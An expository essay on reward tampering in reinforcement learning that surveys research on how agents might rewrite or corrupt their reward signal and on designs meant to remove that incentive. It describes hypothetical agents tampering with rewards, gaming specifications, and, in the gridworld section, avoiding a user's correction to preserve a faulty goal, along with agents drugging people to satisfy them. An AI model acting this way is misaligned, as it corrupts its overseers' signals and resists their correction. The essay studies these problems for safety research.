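# Preventing reward tampering, and what it costs model-free learning

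## Reward tampering, and learning with and without a model of the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards more often. A chess program might be rewarded for winning, and a factory robot for assembling parts correctly. In reward tampering, the agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces it. For example, the chess program might rewrite the code that computes its reward, so that it gets a high reward without winning.

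Several agent designs remove the incentive to tamper with reward. They are easiest to apply to agents that use a model of the world to predict where a plan will lead, but much of practical reinforcement learning avoids planning because it is slow and takes a lot of computation. How serious this problem is depends on the details of how an agent learns from reward.

### How an agent learns from reward

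*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent picks an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, this is a Markov decision process (MDP).

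An agent that only grabbed the largest immediate reward would play terrible chess, so most methods estimate something longer-term, the value function:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Here $r_0, r_1, r_2$ are the rewards at successive steps, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

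Nobody hands the agent this function. It has to estimate it, and the classic recipe is Q-learning, which corrects the estimate a little after every step. It first builds a target out of the reward that just arrived and the estimated value of the best next action:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

Then it moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,y$$

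The learning rate $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The index $b$ runs over the actions available in the new state. The gap between the target and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error. If the episode has ended, the $\max$ term is zero.

Murphy works through an example with a corridor of five cells. Both end cells stop the episode. Entering the bottom one, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 1$ and all estimates starting at zero, the first time the agent steps from the third inner cell into the goal, the estimate for that move becomes 1. In the next episode, the agent steps down from the second inner cell to the third, and the estimate for that move becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. An episode later, the estimate for moving down from the first inner cell becomes 0.81. The agent can now follow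 the rising estimates to the goal without ever having stored a map of the corridor.

The $r$ in the update is simply the number that arrived. Neither equation has a term for where the number came from.

### Looking up a value, or simulating a plan

Q-learning is model-free. To act, the agent looks up $Q(s,a)$ for each available action and takes the action with the highest value. A model-based agent instead learns how the environment moves from state to state. For each candidate plan, it predicts the states that would follow, scores each state with a reward function, and adds up the scores. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest total, and usually plans again at the next step.

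Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, give a recent example of the scoring. Their agent adjusts its policy before each real action by imagining futures of $H$ steps, and it scores an imagined future as

$$\hat{r}_0 + \gamma \hat{r}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} \hat{r}_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat{Q}_H$$

where $\hat{r}_j$ is the predicted reward at imagined step $j$. The predictions come from a reward model, fitted beforehand to recorded rewards, which the agent can apply to any state, including states it has never visited. This ability to ask for a verdict on an imagined state goes by the name of query access. The last term contains $\hat{Q}_H$, an ordinary learned value, standing in for everything beyond the horizon. So even this planner leans on an estimate that came from received reward.

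Simulation takes a lot of computation. In the method of Deb and colleagues, most of the computation at each step goes into generating the imagined futures and working back through them to adjust the policy. The traditional complaint about model-free methods is that they need far more experience to find a good policy, which is a problem when gathering that experience wears down a real robot.

That complaint has weakened. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model-free method called MR.Q in 118 environments with the same settings. During training, MR.Q learns to predict upcoming states and rewards to improve its internal features, but it never plans with those predictions. It was the strongest method overall on the continuous-control benchmarks, ahead of the well-known model-based agents TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. DreamerV3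 did better on Atari games, with a model 40 times the size. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the benefit of a world model on such benchmarks comes mostly from the features, and that search helps reliably only in harder settings such as Go. If they are right, giving up model-free learning for the sake of safety would mean using a great deal more computation, often with little other benefit.

MR.Q already blurs the boundary between model-based and model-free agents, and evidence of planning inside a trained model-free agent blurs it further. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in planner, but they found plans in its internal representations, and when they altered those plans, its behaviour changed accordingly.

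There is also a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. They prove that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ in its environment, with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

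If a transition happens half the time, its probability can be estimated to within about 0.075 from the choices of an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and sequences of up to 101 sub-goals. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment with unchanging rules, in which every state is reachable from every other. It assumes nothing about training, so it also covers model-free agents. It doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action, because their choices need not reveal any model.

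"Model-free" is therefore a poor guide to what a trained network contains, though it still accurately describes how reward enters training. The Sokoban agent may plan, but whatever rewards it received during training shaped its plans, and it has no separate reward function that a designer could extract and inspect. For reward tampering, this matters more than whether the weights contain a model of the world.

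### Next reward, total reward, and reaching a goal

People often say that a model-free agent "predicts reward", which runs together some quite different quantities.

The simplest thing to predict is the next reward. With $\gamma = 0$, the target $y$ is just $r$, so each update moves the estimate towards the average reward for that action. Murphy notes that psychologists call this the Rescorla-Wagner rule, from the study of conditioning in animals. In the corridor, an agent that predicts only the next reward assigns 1 to the final step into the goal and 0 to every other move, so its predictions can't guide it from further away.

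When $\gamma$ is above zero, the same update estimates total discounted future reward. Most agents use this estimate to choose actions, and the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 came from it.

An agent can also learn its probability of success, which Richens and colleagues define as the probability that its path through the environment satisfies a given goal. Temporal-difference learning can estimate this if, in place of the reward, it receives 1 when the goal occurs and 0 otherwise, the episode ends when the goal occurs, and $\gamma = 1$. If an agent in the corridor moves up or down on a coin flip, its chance of ending at the rewarded end is 1/4 from the first inner cell, 1/2 from the middle and 3/4 from the third. These probabilities would stay the same if the reward there were 50 instead of 1, but the total reward would change. The agent still needs a detector that signals when the goal has occurred,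 and it may be able to interfere with that detector just as it may with a reward.

### What counts as tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two quantities that textbooks treat as one. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, and the intended reward is the number it would receive if reward correctly tracked the designers' task. The implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, computes the observed reward from information about the state. At time $t$, the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $S_t$ is the state, $\Theta_t$ are the parameters that determine the reward function in force at that time, and $\Theta_*$ are the parameters the designers would want.

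In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function or its output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable enough agent could use it to write itself a score. (The bug is real; the agent is hypothetical.)

Feedback tampering is a form of reward tampering that works through the people or data that train or update the reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent whose manufacturer sends it wireless updates. The agent works out how to write an update itself that would install a reward function with a constant, maximum reward.

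Input tampering corrupts the information the reward function receives, without changing the function itself. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

All of this assumes that the agent's actions can affect the mechanism that produces its reward. In a sealed simulation, they usually can't. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the real world every task specification is stored physically, as a file on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and an agent acting in the world may be able to change either.

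Reward tampering is easy to confuse with the more familiar problem of gaming, in which an agent exploits a reward function that measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the scoring program was unchanged and received accurate information throughout. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means getting high observed reward without doing the intended task. A better reward function would have fixed the agent's behavior in CoastRunners,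 but it doesn't help against an agent that can replace that function.

The distinction between gaming and reward tampering is not always clear. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator. They classify this as gaming, but the evaluator's judgments were training the reward model, so one could equally call it feedback tampering. Everitt and colleagues concede that the distinction is blurry. Their definition depends on which part of the environment one reads as the reward function and which conditions the designers were counting on, and a bare MDP specifies neither. They even class input tampering as a special type of gaming.

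### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

To make the problem concrete, Everitt and colleagues use a small gridworld. The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. The grid contains a diamond, two rocks, a wall and a goal area, and the designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. The observed reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

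The two parameters are tiles on the grid, and each one's value flips between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent stands on it. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values, $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. At the start, the implemented reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The designers are counting on the agent to visit the user's tile, which corrects the error, and to stay off the parameter tiles.

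Everitt and colleagues analyse this with a causal influence diagram, a graph of what can affect what in a decision problem. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are the quantities it maximises, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow means that one node can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

In such a diagram, the agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a quantity $X$, meaning a reason to change $X$ because doing so leads to more reward, only if $X$ lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. If every path from $X$ to a reward passes through the agent's own decisions, its only possible reason to influence $X$ is to make $X$ more informative. An arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing one, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

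Now take the agent's first action, $A_1$, in the gridworld. It affects the next state $S_2$, which affects the next reward $R_2$:

$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

This is the route the designers have in mind. The agent pushes a diamond, the diamond ends up somewhere better, and reward follows. But the action can also change the parameters, and the parameters also determine the reward:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

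The usual diagram of an MDP cannot show this path, because it treats the reward function as fixed and has no node for $\Theta_2$. A standard agent maximises the sum of observed rewards, so a reward that comes through $\Theta_2$ counts just as much as one that comes through $S_2$.

The optimal standard agent uses both routes. It sets both parameters to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is $1 - 1 = 0$. Another rock would raise the observed reward by one and lower the intended reward by one. The incentive to tamper would vanish only in unusual cases, such as if the implemented reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state.

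Trained agents do find such routes. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report experiments on a different version of the grid, which initially rewards diamonds but lets the agent change that rule by pushing a word around. A standard learner soon discovered that tampering increased its observed reward. It received more observed reward than an agent designed not to tamper but collected far fewer diamonds, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have picked the wrong agent.

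A model-free learner can also fail at its task when it has little to gain from tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, to train agents on a puzzle that required them to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for solving the puzzle, the agents earned a bonus for relieving three simulated needs, and one spare action reset all three needs to zero. Using that action is input tampering, because it changes the readings that go into the bonus formula but leaves the formula intact. Agents learned the puzzle in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

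This result is strange because the reset could earn so little. The bonus rewards reductions in a quantity that starts each episode at 0.75, and later increases cancel earlier reductions, so no episode can yield more than 0.75 in bonus however often the agent presses. On each of the 200 puzzle layouts that Metoyer sampled, at least one route that solved the puzzle earned more than that in total. The best behaviour was to press once or twice and then solve the puzzle. The trained agents never learned to do this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. In one configuration, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to restore performance on the task in every run. An influence diagram describes what an agent stands to gain, so it would not have predicted this kind of failure, in which an easy source of reward kept the agents from learning a policy that earned more.

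Designers can cut the path through $\Theta_2$ at either of its two arrows. Cutting the first means locking the reward function where the agent's actions cannot reach it, though Everitt, Kumar and Hutter doubt that this would hold indefinitely against increasingly capable agents. Cutting the second means changing what the agent maximises so that altered parameters no longer count in its favour, for instance by scoring predicted futures with the agent's current reward function. A planner has an obvious place to make that change, because its reward function is a separate part that it applies to predicted states. A model-free learner gets one number per step, which already mixes the effect of moving a diamond with the effect of flipping a switch. Everitt and colleagues suggest in the same post that most model-based algorithms would convert fairly easily, but that model-free ones "may pose more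 of a challenge". The question is whether removing the path through the reward function also removes what makes model-free methods worth having, which is their ability to learn from reward with little computation.

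## Evaluating plans with the reward function the agent has now

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits moves such as "Knight F3", and its reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either player has just won. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's reward function with one that always returns 1. An agent that plans for the rewards it will receive would submit this command, because rewards run from 0 to 1 and the new function gives the maximum at every step. An agent that evaluates the same plan with its current reward function would not. After the change, it would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones and would start to lose, and its current reward function gives lost games a low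 score.

Everitt and colleagues call this way of judging plans current-reward-function optimisation, or current-RF optimisation, in their 2021 paper containing the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The idea is much older than the name, and its earlier versions show what other conditions must hold for it to work.

### How the idea developed

Everitt and colleagues think that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem, while designing an abstract program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, has this program search for proofs about itself. It carries out a rewrite only once it has proved that

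$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching})$$

where $u$ is the utility function, a formal statement of the program's goal. The utility function is part of the code too, so the program may replace it, but only with one that is provably better by the standard of the old one.

Whether that rule prevents reward tampering depends on the function used to judge plans. Schmidhuber's typical choice for $u$ is the expected sum of future reward inputs, which are numbers that reach the program from outside. A program with this goal has little reason to rewrite $u$, but it still has a reason to take control of whatever sends the numbers. Schmidhuber mentions "uninteresting" environments where the best policy is to stimulate a pleasure centre repeatedly, as fast as possible. There the program might delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for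 proofs. To prevent reward tampering, the current function has to score what happens in the world rather than the reward inputs the program receives.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, made that separation explicit. He argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that very capable agents of this kind would often work at cross-purposes to people. His alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, has no reward signal to maximise. It applies a utility function directly to possible histories of its own actions and observations. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write down a one-step version with states in place of histories:

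$$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

$B(s \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to ending up in state $s$ if it takes action $a$. The formula contains no reward, so the agent gains nothing by altering rewards.

An agent that judges plans by its present standards can still change itself, because this rules out only changes that are bad by those standards. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, compared several kinds of agent that can modify their own code, and tested their intuitions on an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains it, the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way, but must make itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, because the offer is the best option by its present standards. If it was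 wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

Abram Demski, who studies agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the two designs to the philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that Paris is large uses the word to talk about a city, while someone who says that "Paris" has five letters mentions the word itself. A standard agent maximises "the output of the reward function", whatever that function turns out to be, so it can succeed by replacing the function. An observation-utility agent uses its current function to evaluate an imagined future and acts on the result.

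Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that an advanced standard agent will work against each of its designers' attempts to stop it from wireheading, an older name for reward tampering. When the designers switch to an observation-utility agent, "the problem vanishes". Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading" in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The hard problem arises when the agent ought to maximise something like a person's satisfaction, which nobody can install in the agent as a finished function.

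### One index in the objective

In the notation of the gridworld, a standard agent at time $k$ chooses its plan to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where $m$ is the last step of the episode. A current-RF agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The only difference is the index on $\Theta$. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function in force at that future time, while the current-RF agent scores all of them with the reward function in force at time $k$.

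Suppose the gridworld's parameters start at $+1$ for rocks and $-1$ for diamonds, and compare two plans. In the first, the agent leaves the parameter tiles alone and pushes a rock into the goal area. In the second, it flips the diamond parameter to $+1$ and then pushes in a rock and a diamond. For each step after the objects are in place, the standard agent scores the first plan at 1 and the second at 2. The current-RF agent also scores the first plan at 1, but it scores the second at $1 - 1 = 0$ because its current parameters value the diamond at $-1$, so it gains nothing by flipping the parameter.

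The agent's plans might score higher under a more generous $\Theta_k$, but $\Theta_k$ was set before the agent chose its action at $k$, so that action can't change it. The reward parameters can still change later, by accident or because somebody changes them, and the agent at $k+1$ then plans with $\Theta_{k+1}$.

As a result, an agent in the gridworld may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after its parameters change, several more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Economists and decision theorists call such self-contradictory behaviour time-inconsistent. The agent that plans at $k$ therefore has to assume either that its later actions will serve the reward function it has now or that they will serve the one it will have then.

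### Planning as if the goal will never change

The simpler option is to ignore the problem. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does so TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. It plans as though it will choose all its later actions using its current reward function. The idea comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt. At each time step $t$, the agent predicts where each candidate policy would lead and acts on the one with the highest expected total reward, as model-based agents usually do. It scores every predicted state, up to the end of the episode, with $R(\cdot\,; \theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ are the parameters in force at $t$. At the next step, it looks up the parameters again and replans with their new values if they have changed.

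The design therefore needs a predictor of states, and query access to the reward function so that the agent can score those states. An agent that maximises observed reward can plan without either. In the version that Everitt and colleagues give for comparison, the agent predicts future rewards directly and adds them up, so it can treat the reward function as a black box. This also gives the agent an incentive to tamper, because an accurate reward predictor will predict that tampering increases reward.

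Query access is easy to provide when the reward function is a program on a nearby computer, which will accept any string of bits as input. It is much harder when the reward comes from a person who presses a button after watching what the agent did, because nobody can press the button for thousands of imagined futures per second. A designer would have to train a reward model to stand in for the person. Searching over plans also takes computation. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves, so outside toy problems a planner can only try a sample of the possible plans.

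### Planning around one's later selves

A TI-considering agent takes its own future changes of mind into account. It treats its later selves rather like other players in a game, who will pursue whatever reward function they hold when their turn comes, and it looks for the action that turns out best by its present function given what they will do. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode. At the final decision there are no later selves to worry about, so for every possible state $s$ and every possible setting $\theta$ of the parameters, the agent works out which action is best according to $\theta$. Then it moves one decision earlier and computes, for each state, setting and action,

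$$Q_k(s, \theta, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=k+1}^{m} R(S_i; \theta) \,\middle|\, s, \theta, a, \pi_{k+1}, \dots, \pi_{m-1}\right]$$

The agent has already worked out the policies $\pi_{k+1}, \dots, \pi_{m-1}$ for its later selves. Each policy is optimal under the parameters that self will hold, but the scores all use the present $\theta$. The agent records the action with the highest $Q_k$ as $\pi_k(s, \theta)$, then moves back one step and repeats until it reaches the present.

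This agent has to predict the reward parameters as well as the states, and plan for parameter settings it may never have. The gridworld's two switches allow four settings, which makes the table of decisions four times as large. Nobody could write out such a table for a reward model with millions of learned weights, so a designer would have to use a rough approximation.

Model-free learners seem to split the same way. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, and that some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering.

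### A detour around the user

In the gridworld, the two agents do opposite things. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting cell, and if the agent touches it, the agent's parameters are corrected. Because there is a wall to one side, the agent has to take a detour to reach the rocks and the diamond without touching the tile.

The TI-considering agent takes the detour to avoid the user. It can predict that if it visits the user, it will later push the diamond into the goal area and keep the rocks out, which earns $-1$ per step under its current parameters. If it takes the detour, it will still aim to gather rocks. For the same reason, it stays off the parameter tiles. It then gathers rocks for the rest of the episode, as its faulty reward function specifies.

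The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. But it plans as though it would keep gathering them whatever happened to its parameters, so it treats the user's tile like any other tile, and a detour would only waste time. It walks across the tile, the correction takes effect, and at the next step it starts gathering diamonds, as the designers intended. It got the correction only because the direct route happened to pass the user. If a parameter tile had been on that route, the agent would have walked over that too.

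### What has to hold for the guarantees

Everitt and colleagues prove that a TI-considering agent can have only one instrumental goal concerning its reward function, which is to preserve it, and that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. Preserving, in this sense, still allows the agent to accept a different reward function, as long as every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one. For example, the agent could swap a slow program for a faster one that leads to the same behaviour.

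Both results require the reward function to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people or machines can read it and respond to what they find, the agent may have a reason to change it to influence them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that alters its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. The Simpleton Gambit is another example, because the environment in Orseau and Ring's set-up can read the agent's code and so can reward it for having different code. Privacy is a strong assumption for any agent whose developers inspect it to decide whether to deploy it.

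Both results also require state-based reward functions, meaning that the score for a time step may depend on the state of the world at that time but not on the reward parameters in force then. Schmidhuber's typical utility function, the sum of rewards received, is not state-based if a modifiable program produces the rewards, because the sum then depends on what that program has become. A designer can also violate the requirement by adding a penalty for any change to the reward function as a safety measure, since the agent would then care about the reward function for its own sake. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that such a penalty is unnecessary and could block useful changes, such as a speed-up that leaves behaviour essentially the same.

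The TI-considering agent needs one more assumption, that reward functions are uninformative. This means that someone who knows the current state and action can learn nothing more about the next state from the reward parameters. In practice, people often change a reward function because they know something about the world, so an agent can learn from the change. An agent that wants this information may tamper with its reward function just to see how the user reacts. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have this incentive, because it plans as if its later selves won't observe any later reward function and so couldn't use the information.

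Everitt and colleagues admit that in many settings these conditions will only partly hold, and they recommend judging case by case how much each failure matters. That seems right, but it means the proofs can't guarantee that an agent trained in a messy real setting will leave its reward function alone. They show only that certain reasons for tampering are absent from the agent's objective.

### Protection or correction

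In 2016, Everitt, Filan and colleagues compared three designs and firmly favored the agent that considers its future changes. Their "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, and they proved that no policy beats switching to a function that always returns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, that yields a total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the most that any policy could get. Their "ignorant" agent corresponds to the TI-ignoring one. They proved that it assigns the same value to a plan whether or not the plan includes a self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. Their "realistic" agent corresponds to the TI-considering one. They proved that an optimal agent of this kind keeps choosing actions that are optimal by its original utility function, whatever policies it adopts later. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy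 leaves the agent unmodified. The newer theorem is more useful for judging what could go wrong because it covers every optimal policy.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016) concluded that self-modification is harmless only if the agent both anticipates its effects and judges them by its current utility function. The TI-ignoring agent is defective by that standard because it does not anticipate how changing its reward function would change its later behavior, but five years later it was the agent that did the intended task in the gridworld.

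The proofs are compatible, but they have different starting points. The 2016 paper measures an agent's performance by its initial utility function, which it assumes captures what people want, whereas the gridworld begins with an incorrect reward function. An agent that protects its reward function also protects any mistakes in it. The 2016 paper already lists this among the drawbacks of its preferred design, since the agent will resist if the designers try to fix a function they got wrong.

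The same agent may resist other features that its designers built in on purpose. Learning agents usually take a random action now and then to discover something new. Random actions tend to lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. If it is supposed to refine its goal as it learns, it may modify itself to stop learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that acquire their values gradually face this kind of conflict, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

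Even a constant reward function doesn't remove the problem if the planner has a limited horizon, as practical planners do. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that looks $N$ steps ahead. One step later, it will look one step further and make sacrifices for something its earlier self didn't care about. The earlier self would therefore prefer a successor that looks only $N-1$ steps ahead, then $N-2$, and so on. Similarly, people who care only about the next three years might happily take out a loan due in year four, and would like to prevent their future selves from worrying about it.

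A TI-ignoring agent has none of these motives and won't resist a correction, but it also won't go out of its way to get one. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and asking where the customer is takes away 0.1. By the drone's present, undecided goal, either destination scores 0.5 whether or not it asks. Asking would therefore lower the total to 0.4, so a drone that judges everything by its present goal won't ask. By the goal the drone would have after asking, the total is 0.9, which makes asking the sensible choice.

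Dewey's answer was the value learner, an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and has fixed rules for what counts as evidence about it. It scores each possible history with the utility functions that would be likely given that history, so it can recognize when asking about its utility function would be useful. Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers can easily miss this dependence on the history. A designer who scores simulated futures with the best current guess at the goal builds a TI-ignoring agent, even without intending to.

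Everitt and colleagues write that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Designers seldom get a reward function right at the first attempt, which favours the TI-ignoring agent while they are still finding mistakes. But that agent doesn't check where a change comes from, so it would accept parameters changed by an intruder or a cosmic ray as readily as those changed by its designers.

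### A reward function that was wrong from the start

Neither agent can tell whether its reward function is bad. The boat in CoastRunners would still have circled the lagoon if it had planned with current-RF optimisation, because the unaltered scoring rule favoured circling. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. In the words of the 2016 paper, safety against self-modification is "of little consolation" when the original function is bad. The designs also don't protect the function's inputs from tampering. The chess agent might leave its reward function alone and alter the program that displays the board, a problem that needs a separate remedy.

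Having the agent learn from people what they want leads to Demski's hard problem. Somebody has to define "how much the human likes the plan", and Demski observes that the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. Demski and Garrabrant consider a drug that would make people easier to satisfy. An observation-utility agent whose goal is to satisfy people could have a reason to hand it out, which would change the people without changing the reward function. Scoring the plan with the present reward function doesn't help, because that function gives a high score to a future full of drugged and contented people.

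Demski discusses one way to avoid this problem, the approval-directed agent, which picks each action according to how much a person would approve of it and doesn't plan to maximise approval over time. Such an agent has no long-range plan that could include drugging people. But it needs a learned model of human approval that its designers can trust, and it has to compete with agents that have the considerable advantage of planning ahead.

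## What model-free learning loses when the reward signal cannot be trusted

A current-RF agent ignores the reward it receives and uses its current reward function to score the states it predicts. A model-free learner can't simply do the same, because it doesn't predict states and the reward it receives is its only evidence about whether an action was worth taking.

### Where tampering enters the update

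In the gridworld's notation, the target that Q-learning builds after the agent acts at time $t$ is

$$y = R(S_{t+1}; \Theta_{t+1}) + \gamma \max_b Q_{\text{old}}(S_{t+1}, b)$$

The parameters $\Theta_{t+1}$ are the ones in force when the reward arrives, and the agent's latest action may have changed them. If the agent stepped on a parameter tile, the update credits that step with any extra reward that follows. The algorithm is working correctly when this happens, because it is meant to estimate the total reward that will arrive, and tampering increases that total. More experience or a larger network would only make the estimate more accurate.

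One might try the remedy that works for planners and change an index, so that the learner scores $S_{t+1}$ with $\Theta_t$, the parameters it held when it chose the action. This fails because of the $\max$ term. The stored estimate for $S_{t+1}$ comes from updates at later steps, when the agent already holds the altered parameters. The altered function's generous scores therefore travel back through the stored estimates to the act of tampering. To keep them out, every update has to use the same parameters $\theta$:

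$$y_\theta = R(s';\theta) + \gamma \max_b Q_\theta(s',b)$$

A planner already does this, because each time it plans, it scores the whole imagined future with one reward function. A Q-learner would need a separate set of estimates $Q_\theta$ for every reward function it might end up with, which means four sets in the gridworld.

Adding a world model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a result about value estimates that are weighted sums of features of the state and action. Ordinary temporal-difference learning settles on the same weights as a model-based calculation,

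$$\mathbf{w} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t W^t \mathbf{w}_r$$

where $\mathbf{w}_r$ predicts the next reward from the features and $W$ predicts the next features. If a designer fits both to experience that includes tampering, the model-based calculation values tampering just as highly as Q-learning does. Its advantage is that $\mathbf{w}_r$ is a separate part, which the designer could replace with something more trustworthy. The model-free learner only ever stores $\mathbf{w}$.

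### Ten steps of work, or nine of free reward

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, with no discounting, and the agent chooses at the start whether to do the task or tamper with its reward. If it does the task, it receives a reward of 1 per step. If it tampers, it receives 0 on the first step and 10 on each of the other nine, but does none of the task.

| Choice | Total reward that arrives | Total by the original reward function |
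|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper | 90 | 0 |

If the original function is correct, the last column is also the intended reward. The signal gives tampering 90 and work 10, so learning from it favours tampering, whereas the original function gives work 10 and tampering 0.

The learner needs only a few attempts at tampering to come to prefer it. If the learning rate is 1 and all estimates start at 0, the estimate for tampering is still 0 after the first attempt, because no reward arrived and the next state had no value yet. But the estimates for the nine later steps have all risen to 10. The estimate for tampering rises to 10 on the second attempt and 20 on the third, which is already more than work can ever earn. By the tenth attempt it has reached 90. Random exploration could easily produce the first few attempts.

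Discounting makes little difference unless it is extreme. Tampering still yields a higher discounted return for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a reward three steps away counts for a thousandth of its value, so an agent that discounted heavily enough to prefer work to tampering would be useless for most tasks.

A planner that scores all ten steps with the original function chooses work. Practical planners usually look only a few steps ahead and use a learned value for the rest, which can undo the protection. Suppose a planner simulates three steps, scores them with the original function, and adds a value learned from received reward. Work gets $3 + 7 = 10$ and tampering gets $0 + 70 = 70$, so the planner tampers. To prevent this, the learned value has to come from trusted scores as well.

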